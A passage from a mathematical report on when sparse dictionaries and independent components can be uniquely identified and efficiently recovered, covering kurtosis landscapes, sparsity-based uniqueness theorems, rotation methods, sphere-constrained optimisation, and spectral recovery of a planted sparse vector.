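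Kurtosis has no local maxima between the features. On the circle through two features, at angle φ from the first, it is κ(3 + cos 4φ)/4, which falls from 27 at one feature to 13.5 halfway and rises to 27 at the other. Belkin, Rademacher and Voss (2014) prove a general version in *Eigenvectors of Orthogonally Decomposable Functions*. They consider a sum of functions gᵢ(qᵢ), one for each hidden perpendicular direction, where qᵢ is the coordinate along that direction. If each |gᵢ(√t)| is strictly convex and some milder conditions hold, the hidden directions are exactly the local maxima of the sum's absolute value on the sphere. For the fourth power, g(√t) is proportional to t², which is strictly convex. For variance, it is proportional to t, which is not strictly convex, and only the direction of greatest variance is a maximum. The result still holds if the coefficients have different kurtoses,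 and it explains why algorithms that search for local maxima of kurtosis can find features one at a time.

When the features have different kurtoses κᵢ, the formula becomes Σ κᵢqᵢ⁴. In the single-feature model only one κᵢ is nonzero, so the excess kurtosis along a direction is κ times the fourth power of its overlap with v. This is very small for a random direction. With κ = 27 and the typical overlap of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, the excess kurtosis is 0.0027, compared with 0.8 when all 100 features are sparse.

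Kurtosis can also fail to detect a sparse feature. Consider a coefficient that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise ±√3 with equal probability. Its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is 3, the same as a Gaussian's, so κ = 0 and the landscape is flat. Comon's theorem still applies because, as Forré points out, identifiability requires only that the coefficients be non-Gaussian. Finding this feature would require a different measure, such as the sixth moment.

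### More features than dimensions

The kurtosis argument also fails for the three-armed star because, for every unit vector, the fourth powers of its inner products with the three features sum to 9/8.

Even when a dictionary is overcomplete, the distribution of the data determines it up to order, sign and scale if the coefficients are all independent and non-Gaussian and no two features are parallel. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* covers the remaining case, in which one coefficient is Gaussian. But the coefficients of the star are not independent, because exactly one is active at a time. For such data, sparsity itself has to make the dictionary unique.

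Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data point uses at most k of the m features. They also require the original dictionary to have a spark greater than 2k, called the *spark condition*, so that sparse descriptions are unique. Given enough suitably varied data, any dictionary that describes every point with at most k features must then match the original, up to the order and scale of the features. This second dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition.

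With k = 1, the data lie on m lines, and an alternative dictionary must put one of its m features on each line. With k = 2 and three features in three dimensions, the data lie on three planes, one for each pair of features. An alternative dictionary must cover the same planes with its own pairs of features. Any two of the planes meet along the line of the feature they share, so the alternative features must lie on the same lines as the originals.

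The general proof has the same two stages. In one version, each of the C(m, k) possible sets of k features produces k·C(m, k) samples, and any k samples from the same set are linearly independent. An alternative dictionary also has only C(m, k) such sets, so at least k samples from each original set must share one of them. Those k samples span the original set's k-dimensional subspace, so the k features in the alternative set span it too. Hillar and Sommer then intersect these subspaces to get subspaces of dimension k − 1, and repeat until only lines are left.

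This version needs k·C(m, k)² samples, about 28 quadrillion for 100 features with five active at a time. If the dictionary is fixed in advance and the coefficients are random, k + 1 samples from each set of active features are enough with probability one, or about 450 million in total. Hillar and Sommer say computer experiments suggest that fewer samples than these bounds are enough. The counts are large because the proof covers every possible set of active features.

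Good reconstruction is therefore evidence of recovery if it is exact, covers enough varied data and uses at most k active features. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that ran sparse coding on image patches compressed to half their dimension by a random matrix. The learned features looked like noise, but the familiar striped features appeared when the experimenters correlated the coefficients with the original patches, which shows that a dictionary can look meaningless and still give the right coefficients.

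Not every combination of features has to occur. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* replaces that requirement with the *singleton intersection property*: for each feature, the active sets that contain it have no other feature in common. Arrange 100 features in a 10 × 10 grid, and let each data point use either one full row or one full column. Twenty active sets are then enough, because the row and the column that contain a feature meet only there. (The proof still needs an enormous number of samples from each set.)

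Recovery is sometimes possible even when the spark condition fails. The same paper gives an example with six features in five dimensions: the coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Since e₁ + e₃ = v − e₅, a point with two active features can have more than one set of coefficients. The data still determine the dictionary if the six features are arranged in a ring and only neighboring pairs are active together.

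### Features that always occur together

If two features a₁ and a₂ are always active together, the singleton intersection property fails and no amount of data can separate them by sparsity. Replacing them with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₁ − a₂)/√2, and their coefficients with (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, leaves every data point and the typical number of active features unchanged. Sparsity can therefore identify only the plane that contains the two features. If the two coefficients are also Gaussian and independent whenever they are active, their joint distribution is rotationally symmetric in the whitened plane, and no other method can separate the features either.

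If the two coefficients are always equal, sparsity favors the wrong answer, because one merged feature along a₁ + a₂ can represent what would otherwise take two features.

A one-sided dependence can have the same effect. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies dictionaries that minimize squared error plus the penalty |s|, with coefficients that can't be negative. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another is. For example, suppose a parent feature p and a perpendicular child feature c each have coefficient 1 when active, and c appears only together with p. Describing p + c with the true features gives a penalty of 2, while a single feature pointing along p + c gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The optimal dictionary therefore replaces the child with a merged feature, a pattern that also appears in trained sparse autoencoders.

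Dorrell shows that features are stable, even when they are correlated, if the others still reach the extremes of their usual range while any one of them is off. Independent sparse features meet this condition.

### Gaussian coefficients with a sparse dictionary

If the coefficients are Gaussian, identifying the dictionary requires an assumption about the dictionary itself. Psychologists have made one since the 1940s, when Louis Thurstone argued that each test score should depend on only a few underlying abilities. Rotation methods start from any dictionary that fits the data and rotate it until it has as many near-zero entries as possible. They therefore assume sparsity in the dictionary A, whereas sparse coding assumes it in the coefficients s.

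*Varimax*, the best-known of these methods, usually gives a slightly biased answer. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that under a broad range of conditions the true sparse matrix does not optimize the varimax criterion, so even a search that starts at the true matrix moves away from it. The resulting bias can be as large as the sampling error. The paper's method removes the bias if enough observed variables depend on a single latent variable (a hidden cause, which corresponds to a coefficient here).

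*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear data, x = g(z), where z is a vector of independent Gaussian latent variables and g is an unknown function. It starts with an encoder, a network trained so that its representation of one observation predicts its representation of the next, with the representation constrained to be Gaussian. Earlier work had proved that, under idealized conditions, such an encoder recovers z up to a rotation. This rotation cannot be undone using only the distribution of the encoder's output.

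DSReg instead examines each latent variable's *footprint*, Zheng and colleagues' term for the set of observed variables that respond to it. If one latent affects pixels 1 and 2 and another affects pixels 3 and 4, the footprints contain four entries in total. After a 45-degree rotation of the two latents, each new latent affects all four pixels, so the total rises to eight. The total also rises when one footprint contains the other, as with {1} and {1, 2}, which go from three entries to four. If both footprints are {1, 2}, the total is four before and after, so the rotation can't be detected.

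Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the smallest total recovers every latent, up to order and sign, under two conditions. All the footprints must be different, and the effects of different latents on an observed variable must not cancel in any fixed weighted combination. The second condition excludes an observed variable that is a linear function of two or more latents, because its derivatives are constants and some combination of them is always zero. In their simulations, recovery failed for purely linear maps, but the recovery score exceeded 0.9 once about a tenth of the map was nonlinear.

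The practical algorithm, DSReg, estimates the derivatives by regression on neighboring data points and finds the rotation that minimizes the sum of their absolute values. The score is the average absolute correlation between each true latent and its matched estimate. On exactly rotated Gaussian latents, DSReg scored 0.90, while PCA scored 0.62, varimax 0.64 and FastICA 0.64, no better than a random rotation at 0.64. The baselines used only the latents, so they could not identify the true basis, and their failure mainly confirms the symmetry argument.

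Zheng and colleagues also ran a sparse ICA criterion on the same estimated derivatives, which gives a fairer comparison. On 3DShapes, which contains rendered images of simple objects, the ICA criterion scored 0.76 and DSReg scored 0.92. On dSprites, which contains images of simple two-dimensional shapes, the scores were 0.57 and 0.60, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The encoder limited performance there, since even the best linear readout of its representation explained only about 53% of the variance in the latents. All of these benchmarks use simulated or rendered data with latents that are Gaussian by construction.

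### What each approach assumes

| Approach | Coefficients or latents | Dictionary or map | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with different variances | Linear, perpendicular features | Features with equal variance |
| ICA | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Linear, complete | Gaussian coefficients |
| Kurtosis | Independent, nonzero excess kurtosis | Linear, complete | Features whose excess kurtosis is zero |
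| Exact sparsity | At most k active, in varied combinations | Linear, spark condition | Features that always occur together |
| Varimax | Uncorrelated | Linear, mostly zero entries | Features with many nonzero entries |
| DSReg | Independent Gaussian | Nonlinear, different footprints | Latents with the same footprint |

Coefficients can be sparse without being independent, and vice versa. The star is sparse but its coefficients are dependent, so Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to it and Comon's does not. Independent ±1 coefficients are never zero, so only Comon's theorem applies to them. Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients are both independent and sparse, which makes them an unusually favorable case for proofs and experiments.

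DSReg and varimax can't replace these assumptions in the ordinary sparse coding model. In that model, the map is linear and the features can have any entries, so a rotated dictionary has no more nonzero entries than the true one, and only the coefficients can distinguish the true features from rotated ones.

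## Finding one feature by optimising over directions

When the dictionary is complete, an algorithm can look for one feature at a time, whereas Olshausen and Field's algorithm adjusts all of them together. It searches for a direction q in d dimensions such that most data points have zero projection onto q. There are proofs that gradient descent from a random start succeeds on this smaller problem.

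### Sparse rows in a known subspace

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, turned the search for a dictionary into a search for sparse vectors. If the n samples are the columns of a matrix X and their coefficients are the columns of a matrix S, then X = AS when there is no noise. Row i of S lists how much of feature i each sample contains, and most of its entries are zero. The rows of X are mixtures of these sparse rows. Because A is invertible, the rows of X and the rows of S span the same d-dimensional subspace, called the *row space*. The observer can therefore use X to compute the subspace that contains the rows of S, without knowing S.

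Suppose the features are (1, 1) and (1, −1), not scaled to unit length, and their coefficient rows over five samples are (3, 0, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0, 1). The rows of X are then (3, 2, 0, −1, 1) and (3, −2, 0, −1, −1), which are less sparse than the coefficient rows. Adding the two rows of X gives (6, 0, 0, −2, 0), which is twice the first coefficient row.

Projecting every sample onto a direction q gives the list qᵀX = (Aᵀq)ᵀS. If only entry i of Aᵀq is nonzero, this list is a multiple of row i of S. For perpendicular features, the q that does this is the feature aᵢ. For other complete dictionaries, it is the direction perpendicular to all the other features. That direction usually differs from aᵢ, but whitening makes the two nearly the same.

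Mixing rows makes them less sparse. With θ = 0.1, a single coefficient row is nonzero in 10% of the samples, a mixture of two rows in 19%, and a mixture of ten in 65%, ignoring accidental cancellations. Spielman and colleagues proved that cancellations almost never make a mixture as sparse as a single row if θ is between 1/d and a small constant and n is at least a constant times d log d. With high probability, each row of S then has at most (10/9)θn nonzero entries, while every mixture of two or more rows has more than (11/9)θn. The sparsest vectors in the row space are therefore the rows of S.

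For d = 100, d log d is about 460 samples, compared with Hillar and Sommer's 450 million for random coefficients with five active features. When θ is near 1/d, every method needs at least about d log d samples, because it takes about that many for every feature to appear at least once.

### Replacing the count of nonzeros

Finding the sparsest vector in an arbitrary subspace is NP-hard, as Qu, Sun and Wright (2014) note in *Finding a sparse vector in a subspace*. Random data are far from the worst case, but even there the number of nonzero projections is a poor objective to optimise. A direction q whose overlap with a feature is 0.9999 still gives a nonzero projection for almost all the samples where a random direction does. The count drops only when q is exactly right, so an algorithm has no gradient to follow.

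Three functions of the projection t = q·x can replace the count:

- The absolute value |t|, whose sum over the samples is the ℓ1 norm of qᵀX.
- The smoothed version h(t) = μ log cosh(t/μ), where μ is a small positive number. Far from zero it is close to |t| − μ log 2, and near zero it is close to t²/(2μ), so it has no kink.
- The fourth power t⁴, which the algorithm maximizes instead of minimizing. On whitened data this is the search for large kurtosis.

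The algorithm also needs a constraint, because q = 0 makes every projection zero. Spielman and colleagues picked a data point r and minimized the ℓ1 norm of qᵀX subject to r·q = 1, which is a linear program and so has no bad local minima. With z = Aᵀq and b the coefficients of r, the objective becomes the ℓ1 norm of zᵀS and the constraint becomes b·z = 1. If that norm were exactly proportional to the sum of the |zᵢ|, the minimizer would have a single nonzero entry, at the position where b is largest in magnitude. The program would then return the coefficient row of whichever feature is strongest in r, and different data points would yield different features.

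If the coefficients are sparse enough, the proportionality is close enough for the method to work. Spielman and colleagues proved that the programs recover the whole dictionary from about d² log² d samples if θ is below roughly 1/√d. They also proved that the method fails once θ is much above √(log d/d), because spreading the weight over all the features active in r then gives a lower objective value. With 10,000 features, the limit is on the order of 100 active features per data point.

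Requiring q to have length 1 instead removes this limit. The problem is no longer convex, because a sphere is not a convex set, but its solution is correct for much denser coefficients. We can show why for perpendicular features with Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients. We rotate the axes so that the features are the coordinate axes. Given the set of active features, q·x is Gaussian with a standard deviation proportional to L, the length of the part of q that lies along the active features. The average of |q·x| is therefore proportional to the average of L.

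Since L is between 0 and 1, it is at least L². The average of L² is θ(q₁² + … + q_d²) = θ for every q, so the average of L is at least θ. It equals θ only if L is always 0 or 1. When θ < 1, this means that q has a single nonzero entry. So with unlimited data, the lowest points of the ℓ1 objective on the sphere are exactly the features and their negatives. At θ = 0.1, the average of L is 0.100 at a feature, 0.137 at an equal mix of two and 0.249 at an equal mix of ten.

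Optimising over the sphere has the same advantage in the single-feature model. The linear programs fail in that model too when θ is well above 1/√d. Qu and colleagues proved that the minimum of the ℓ1 objective on the sphere gives the hidden feature exactly for θ up to a constant, using a number of samples proportional to d.

### The landscape in three dimensions

Knowing where the lowest points are doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches them. That depends on the *critical points*, where the slope is zero in every direction along the sphere. Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, first studied a simplified function, the *separable objective*:

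f(q) = h(q₁) + h(q₂) + … + h(q_d).

It corresponds to data in which every point has exactly one active feature.

The slope of h is tanh(t/μ). At a critical point the gradient of f must be parallel to q, so tanh(qᵢ/μ) = cqᵢ with the same constant c for every i. The curve tanh(t/μ) meets the line ct at zero and at no more than one pair of points ±r, so every coordinate of q is 0, r or −r. The critical points are therefore the nonzero vectors whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1, scaled to length 1. In three dimensions there are 3³ − 1 = 26 of them.

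The critical points are the directions from the center of an axis-aligned cube to its corners, the midpoints of its edges and the centers of its faces.

| Type | Example | Place on the cube | Number for d = 3 | Value of f for tiny μ | Number in d dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | (1, 0, 0) | Face center | 6 | 1 | 2d |
| Saddle | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | Edge midpoint | 12 | 1.41 | 3^d − 2^d − 2d − 1 |
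| Maximum | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | Corner | 8 | 1.73 | 2^d |

The six minima are the three features and their negatives, and f has the same value at each. At a *saddle*, the function falls in some directions and rises in others. From (1, 1, 0)/√2, f falls as q moves toward either of the two features that point combines, and rises as q gains a component along the third.

The faces of the cube divide the sphere into six basins, one around each minimum. Gilboa and colleagues proved that, with very small steps, every coordinate smaller than the largest one shrinks to zero. Starting from (3, 2, 1)/√14 therefore leads to the first feature. Starting from (2, 2, 1)/3 leads to the saddle (1, 1, 0)/√2, because the two largest coordinates are equal and stay equal by symmetry. Only starting points on the boundary between basins, where coordinates are exactly tied for largest, fail to reach a feature.

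The picture carries over to realistic data. Bai, Jiang and Sun (2019), in *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, showed that with Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients and unlimited data, the ℓ1 objective has its critical points in exactly the same places. (They use the word "saddle" for the maxima as well.)

### Escaping exponentially many saddles

In an equal mix of any two or more features, with any choice of signs, the pulls of those features balance. The number of these mixes grows exponentially with d. In ten dimensions there are 20 minima, 1,024 maxima and 58,004 saddles. In 100 dimensions there are 200 minima and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ saddles.

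A random start has zero probability of an exact tie, so gradient descent with small steps eventually reaches a minimum, but this could take a very long time because the slope is tiny near a saddle. Gilboa and colleagues point out that on some functions gradient descent from a random start is slow even though every saddle has a downhill direction. The speed depends on how the function curves across the boundaries between basins.

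On the arc between two features, q = (cos φ, sin φ, 0) and f is close to cos φ + sin φ, so f peaks at 45 degrees, on the boundary. If q starts a small angle δ from the peak, the slope is about √2·δ. Because the slope is proportional to δ, the distance from the boundary grows exponentially, and starting a thousand times closer only adds a fixed amount of time. If the function curved upward across the boundary instead, the path would first bend toward the boundary and then pass close to the saddle, and many more starting points would get stuck for a long time.

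Gilboa and colleagues showed that the downward curvature extends along the entire boundary. They measured distance from the boundary by the gap ζ, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the second largest, minus 1. The gap grows geometrically during training, so the time to leave the neighborhood of the boundary depends only on log(1/ζ). In d dimensions, a random start has a gap below ζ₀ with probability at most 2ζ₀ log d. For d = 100, fewer than 1% of starts have a gap below 0.001.

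A random start also has an advantage when there are many features to find. In 100 dimensions, its overlap with a given feature is typically about 0.1, but its largest overlap with any of the 100 features is about 0.27. Gradient descent then increases this largest overlap. The single-feature model has only one feature to find, so a random start usually lacks this advantage.

### Theorems for finite data

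With finitely many samples the objective is a noisy version of its average, and the noise could create new local minima. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, proved that with enough data it does not. They used the log cosh objective, perpendicular features and Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients with θ below ½. The smoothing μ has to be smaller than a constant times both θ/d and d^(−5/4), and the number of samples at least a constant times

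d³ log(d/μθ)/(μ²θ²).

Then, with high probability, the objective has exactly 2d local minima on the sphere, one within about 0.09μ of each feature and each negative.

The proof divides the area around a feature into three zones by the length of q's component perpendicular to the feature. Where this length is below about 0.18μ, the function is bowl-shaped. From there to about 0.022, it slopes steadily toward the feature. Beyond that, up to the boundaries with other basins, it curves downward along the line away from the feature. A perpendicular length of 0.022 means an overlap of 0.9997, so nearly all of the sphere is in the third zone. An algorithm that uses only slopes may slow down there, so Sun and colleagues chose one that also uses curvature.

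Their companion paper, *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015), describes this *trust-region method*. At each step, the method fits a quadratic to the objective around the current q and moves to the lowest point of the quadratic within a small radius. At a saddle the slope is zero, but the quadratic still has a downhill direction. The method reaches a local minimum from any starting point, whereas gradient descent would stay at a saddle or maximum if it started exactly there.

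Gilboa and colleagues extended the guarantee to plain gradient descent from a random start, with the same log cosh objective, perpendicular features and θ below ½. The number of steps to get within a distance ε of a feature is at most

(C/ηθ)·(1/ε + d log(1/ζ₀)),

where η is the step size and C a constant. The second term is the time spent leaving the boundary, and the first is the approach to the feature. The step size itself must shrink roughly as θε/d, so for a fixed accuracy the number of steps grows about as d². The failure probability is 2ζ₀ log d plus terms that vanish as the data grow. Choosing a smaller ζ₀ makes failure less likely at little cost, because the number of steps depends on it only through a logarithm.

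Bai and colleagues dropped the smoothing and minimized the ℓ1 objective itself. This objective has a kink wherever q is perpendicular to a data point, and when q is a feature, most data points are perpendicular to it. A kink has no single slope, so they used *subgradient descent*, which takes any slope between those on the two sides. Each step averages sign(q·x)x over the data, keeps the part perpendicular to q, moves q a little in the direction opposite to that part, and rescales q to length 1.

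They proved that this recovers all d perpendicular features if θ is between 1/d and ½, the number of samples is at least a constant times d⁴ log³ d/θ², and the algorithm runs from at least a constant times d log d random starts. The step size at step k is proportional to k^(−3/8).

The table compares the sample sizes in these theorems for a fixed θ, leaving out constants and logarithms. Spielman and colleagues' theorem requires θ to shrink as d grows, but its sample size does not otherwise depend on θ. The condition number κ is the most that A stretches any vector divided by the least, and it equals 1 when the features are perpendicular.

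| Work | Method | Features | Activity rate | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Linear programs | Complete | Up to about 1/√d | d² |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust region, log cosh | Perpendicular | Below ⅓ | d^5.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust region, log cosh | Complete | Below ⅓ | d⁹κ⁸ |
| Gilboa and colleagues | Gradient descent, log cosh | Perpendicular | Below ½ | Not stated |
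| Bai and colleagues | Subgradient descent, ℓ1 | Perpendicular | 1/d to ½ | d⁴ |

The methods on the sphere work even when a constant fraction of the features are active. With 10,000 features and θ = 0.3, about 3,000 are active in each data point, whereas the linear programs work only with on the order of 100.

### Obtaining the remaining features

Each run finds only one feature, so Sun and colleagues find the others by *deflation*, which means restricting the search, after finding a feature, to directions perpendicular to it. If the true features are perpendicular, this removes exactly that feature's contribution and leaves the same kind of problem in d − 1 dimensions. In the three-dimensional example, the cube becomes a square, with four minima (at the two remaining features and their negatives) and four maxima between them.

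Each local minimum is only close to the true feature, so errors could build up from one round to the next. Sun and colleagues therefore correct each direction before removing it. They solve a linear program like Spielman and colleagues', but with the approximate direction in place of the data point r. They proved that the solution is exactly the right direction if the approximation overlaps with that direction by at least 249/250. After recovering all the coefficient rows, they compute the dictionary by solving the linear equations X = AS.

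For a complete dictionary whose features are not perpendicular, the algorithm first whitens the data. Whitening uses the covariance of the samples instead of the true covariance, so the whitened features are only approximately perpendicular and deflation leaves a small residue, which shrinks with more data. The proof bounds this residue pessimistically, and Sun and colleagues give this as one reason for their large sample size.

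Bai and colleagues use random restarts instead. Each random start has at least a 50% chance of being far enough from the boundaries for their proof to apply, and by symmetry it is then equally likely to find any of the features. Finding all d features is therefore a coupon collector problem, which takes about d log d draws. For d = 100, that means several hundred to a thousand runs, most of which find a feature that was already found. But the runs are independent, so an error in one does not affect the others.

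### The distance between the proofs and practice

The sample sizes in the theorems are much larger than the methods seem to need. Bai and colleagues tested their method with d from 30 to 100 and θ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, using about 5d log d random starts. They counted a feature as found when the error was at most 0.001. The method recovered the whole dictionary once the number of samples passed a constant times d², far below the d⁴ in their theorem. Denser coefficients required more samples. Spielman and colleagues used even fewer samples, 5d log d, or about 1,200 at d = 60. The best version of their method recovered nearly every dictionary they tried, with up to ten active features per sample.

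Running time is also a limit. Bai and colleagues tried an optimizer that took four hours to find one feature with d = 400 and 1.6 million samples, and subgradient descent was about ten times slower.

The theorems assume noiseless data and independent coefficients. Sun and colleagues suggest that independence matters less than it seems. They plotted the log cosh landscape in three dimensions for coefficients with correlated sizes, and at low activity rates the minima remained at the features. But each feature was still active at random, independently of the others, so the plots don't show what happens when features tend to occur together.

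Sun and colleagues also tried independent coefficients that were uniformly distributed when active. As θ increased, the features changed from minima of the objective into maxima. The excess kurtosis of such a coefficient is 1.8/θ − 3, which changes sign at θ = 0.6, so a fourth-power objective reverses as well. An algorithm that only minimizes would then move away from the features, even though they are still identifiable. Sun and colleagues concluded that their method works because of sparsity, not independence. Their theorems assume Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients, a favorable case in which the reversal never happens.

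Real images may also be favorable. Sun and colleagues cut each photograph into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and fitted a dictionary of 64 perpendicular features to it, alternately updating the coefficients and the dictionary. Over 100 random starts per photograph, the final ℓ1 norms differed by less than one part in a thousand. Bad local minima would probably have produced a wider spread. But similar final values do not prove that the dictionaries were the same, and there was no true dictionary to compare them with.

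### Overcomplete dictionaries

The reduction to sparse rows fails when there are more features than dimensions (m > d). The row space of X has at most d dimensions, so it cannot contain all m rows of S. No direction q is perpendicular to every feature but one, unless the others happen to lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

On the three-armed star, minimizing the ℓ1 objective gives the wrong directions. The average of |q·x| is proportional to the sum of |q·aᵢ| over the three features. That sum is 2 when q is one of the features and 1.73 when q is perpendicular to one of them. At 30 degrees, q is perpendicular to the feature at 120 degrees and makes an angle of 30 degrees with each of the other two. The minima are therefore the directions perpendicular to a feature, where a third of the data points project to zero, and the maxima are the features.

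Algorithms with guarantees for overcomplete dictionaries take a different approach. *Dictionary Identification* and related work showed that the true dictionary can be a local minimum of a sparsity objective over whole dictionaries, but gave no efficient way to reach it. Later methods first estimate the dictionary roughly, by clustering the data or from the eigenvectors of a suitable matrix, and then refine the estimate. Sun and colleagues report that these methods recover dictionaries whose features are sufficiently far from parallel, with up to about √d active features per data point. Bai and colleagues doubt that the methods are practical on real data, because the initial estimate depends on the assumed model.

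By 2019, a family of convex relaxations called *sum-of-squares* methods could handle a constant fraction of active features, but they required solving very large optimization problems. Neither approach uses gradient descent from a random start. Sun and colleagues proposed *tight frames* as the next case for their own method. Tight frames are overcomplete dictionaries whose features together cover every direction equally, as the three arms of the star do.

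## How much data one hidden feature requires

The sample sizes proved for complete dictionaries are loose, but tighter bounds are known for the single-feature model, x = sv + g. When the coefficient s is Bernoulli–Gaussian, the best known efficient method needs a number of samples that matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound for a broad family of algorithms.

### A sparse vector in a random subspace

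As before, let the n samples be the columns of a matrix X. Its row space contains the sparse vector vᵀX = (s₁, …, sₙ), where the subscript now counts samples. Directions perpendicular to v contribute only vectors of independent Gaussian numbers, so the row space is a d-dimensional subspace that contains one sparse vector and is otherwise random. Finding either v or the sparse vector gives the other through the linear equations v·xᵢ = sᵢ.

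The subspace version is usually called the *planted sparse vector* problem. Mao and Wein (2021), in *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*, proved that it is equivalent to the single-feature model and remarked that the connection had gone largely unnoticed. They write N for the number of samples, n for the dimension and ρ for the activity rate, so their condition nρ ≪ √N becomes dθ ≪ √n in this report's notation, where ≪ means "smaller by at least a power of a logarithm".

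An observer who is given only the subspace must choose a basis for it. Choosing an orthonormal basis amounts to whitening the samples with their own covariance, which slightly distorts the model. Mao and Wein's recovery theorem also covers this harder version.

### About d samples with unlimited computation

A direction in d dimensions has d − 1 unknowns, so the number of samples, n, must grow at least in proportion to d. In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) proved that this rate is achievable for a complete dictionary with independent coefficients whose excess kurtosis is neither close to zero nor very large. The smallest possible error, measured by the sine of the angle between the estimate and the feature, is about √(d/n). An error of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 100d samples.

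The obvious estimator, which picks the direction with the largest kurtosis over the n samples, does not reach this rate. If q points at one of the samples, that sample's projection onto q is about √d, because that is the sample's length. Its fourth power is about d², which adds about d²/n to the sample fourth moment. With d = 1,000 and n = 10,000 this is 100, while a true feature with θ = 0.1 has a fourth moment of 30. Auddy and Yuan proved that when n is well below d², the direction with the largest sample kurtosis is nearly perpendicular to every feature, so better optimisation cannot help.

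The paper's estimator replaces the plain average with one that limits the influence of extreme values. It has to compute this average for each direction in a grid of up to 9^d directions, or about 10⁹⁵ when d = 100.

### About d² samples for efficient methods

Auddy and Yuan also gave an efficient method that works once the number of samples n is at least about d². It estimates the fourth moments of the data, a table with d⁴ entries, and uses random weights to collapse the table into d × d matrices. The leading eigenvector of a well-chosen matrix overlaps substantially with one feature, and FastICA then refines this eigenvector. FastICA from a random start needs far more data. The final error is about √(d/n), which matches the exhaustive method up to a constant factor.

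The exponent 2 depends on the fourth moment being informative. It is not informative in the earlier example of a coefficient that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise ±√3, because the excess kurtosis is zero. Mao and Wein report that a later spectral method, built from sixth-degree polynomials, recovers this feature when n ≫ d³, and that there is a matching lower bound for low-degree polynomials.

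### Sparser features need fewer samples

For a Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficient in the single-feature model, Mao and Wein proved that an efficient method succeeds when

n ≫ (dθ)² and n ≫ d,

provided that θ is bounded away from 1 and that the feature is active in more than a handful of samples. The table works this out for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Activity rate θ | Excess kurtosis | (dθ)² | d | Order of samples needed |
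|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 250,000 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 297 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A sparser feature is active in fewer samples, but it is larger when it appears, and the increase in size has the greater effect. The two conditions are equal at θ = 1/√d, which is about 0.03 here. Below that rate, the second condition determines how much data is required, and the gap between efficient and unlimited computation disappears, up to logarithmic factors.

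The constants and logarithms matter in practice. At θ = 0.01, a thousand samples contain only about ten in which the feature is active.

Earlier guarantees required more samples for moderately sparse features. At d = 1,000 and θ = 0.1, the guarantee for the alternating-directions method of Qu and colleagues required about d⁴ = 10¹² samples. The guarantee for a spectral method that Hopkins and colleagues proposed in 2016 required d², or a million, and the one for a slower sum-of-squares method required d²θ, or 100,000. Mao and Wein reduced the requirement to 10,000 samples, mainly by analysing a slight variant of the 2016 method more carefully.

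### The spectral method

The method has four steps:

1. For each sample x, compute the weight ‖x‖² − (d − 1), the amount by which its squared length exceeds the expected squared length of its Gaussian part.
2. Multiply the outer product xxᵀ, a d × d matrix, by this weight.
3. Average the weighted matrices over the samples and subtract 3 from each diagonal entry. Call the result M.
4. Take the eigenvector of M whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude. This is the estimate of v, and its inner products with the samples estimate the coefficients.

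The weights favour samples in which the feature is active, because those samples are longer on average. The effect on any one sample can be tiny. With d = 1,000 and θ = 0.1, an active coefficient adds 10 to the squared length on average, while the Gaussian part varies by about 45 from sample to sample. Nobody could pick out the active samples by their length. Averaged over many samples, however, the Gaussian variation cancels and the extra weight on v remains. (At θ = 0.01 an active coefficient adds 100 on average, so many active samples do stand out. Simply keeping the longest samples works when θ ≪ 1/√d.)

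With unlimited data, M can be computed exactly. Along v, the weighted average is the mean of (s² + ‖g‖² − (d − 1))s². The Gaussian terms cancel, which leaves the fourth moment of s, or 3/θ. Along a perpendicular direction u, the average is 3. One unit comes from the average of s², and two come from the fact that a sample with a large component along u is also longer. Subtracting 3 gives

M = κvvᵀ, with κ = 3/θ − 3.

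The only nonzero eigenvalue is the excess kurtosis of the coefficient, and its eigenvector is v.

A rough calculation shows where (dθ)² comes from. Each weight fluctuates by about √(2d), and with n samples these fluctuations give M spurious eigenvalues on the order of d/√n. The true eigenvalue is about 3/θ when θ is small, so it stands out when d/√n is well below 1/θ, that is, when n is well above (dθ)². Mao and Wein's theorem bounds the relative error of the estimated coefficients by dθ/√n + √(d/n), up to logarithms. The estimate is accurate for each sample as well as on average.

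The method also works for the ±1 coefficient, which has an excess kurtosis of −2, so the eigenvalue that stands out is negative. Without the subtraction in step 3, the eigenvalue along v would be 1 and all the others would be 3, so the leading eigenvector would not point along v.

A matrix built from lower powers of the data would not work for either coefficient, because data with a hidden feature first differ from pure noise in their fourth moments. The mean is zero and the covariance is the identity, as in all whitened data. Every third moment is also zero, because s and each Gaussian component are symmetric about zero.

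### What the lower bounds rule out

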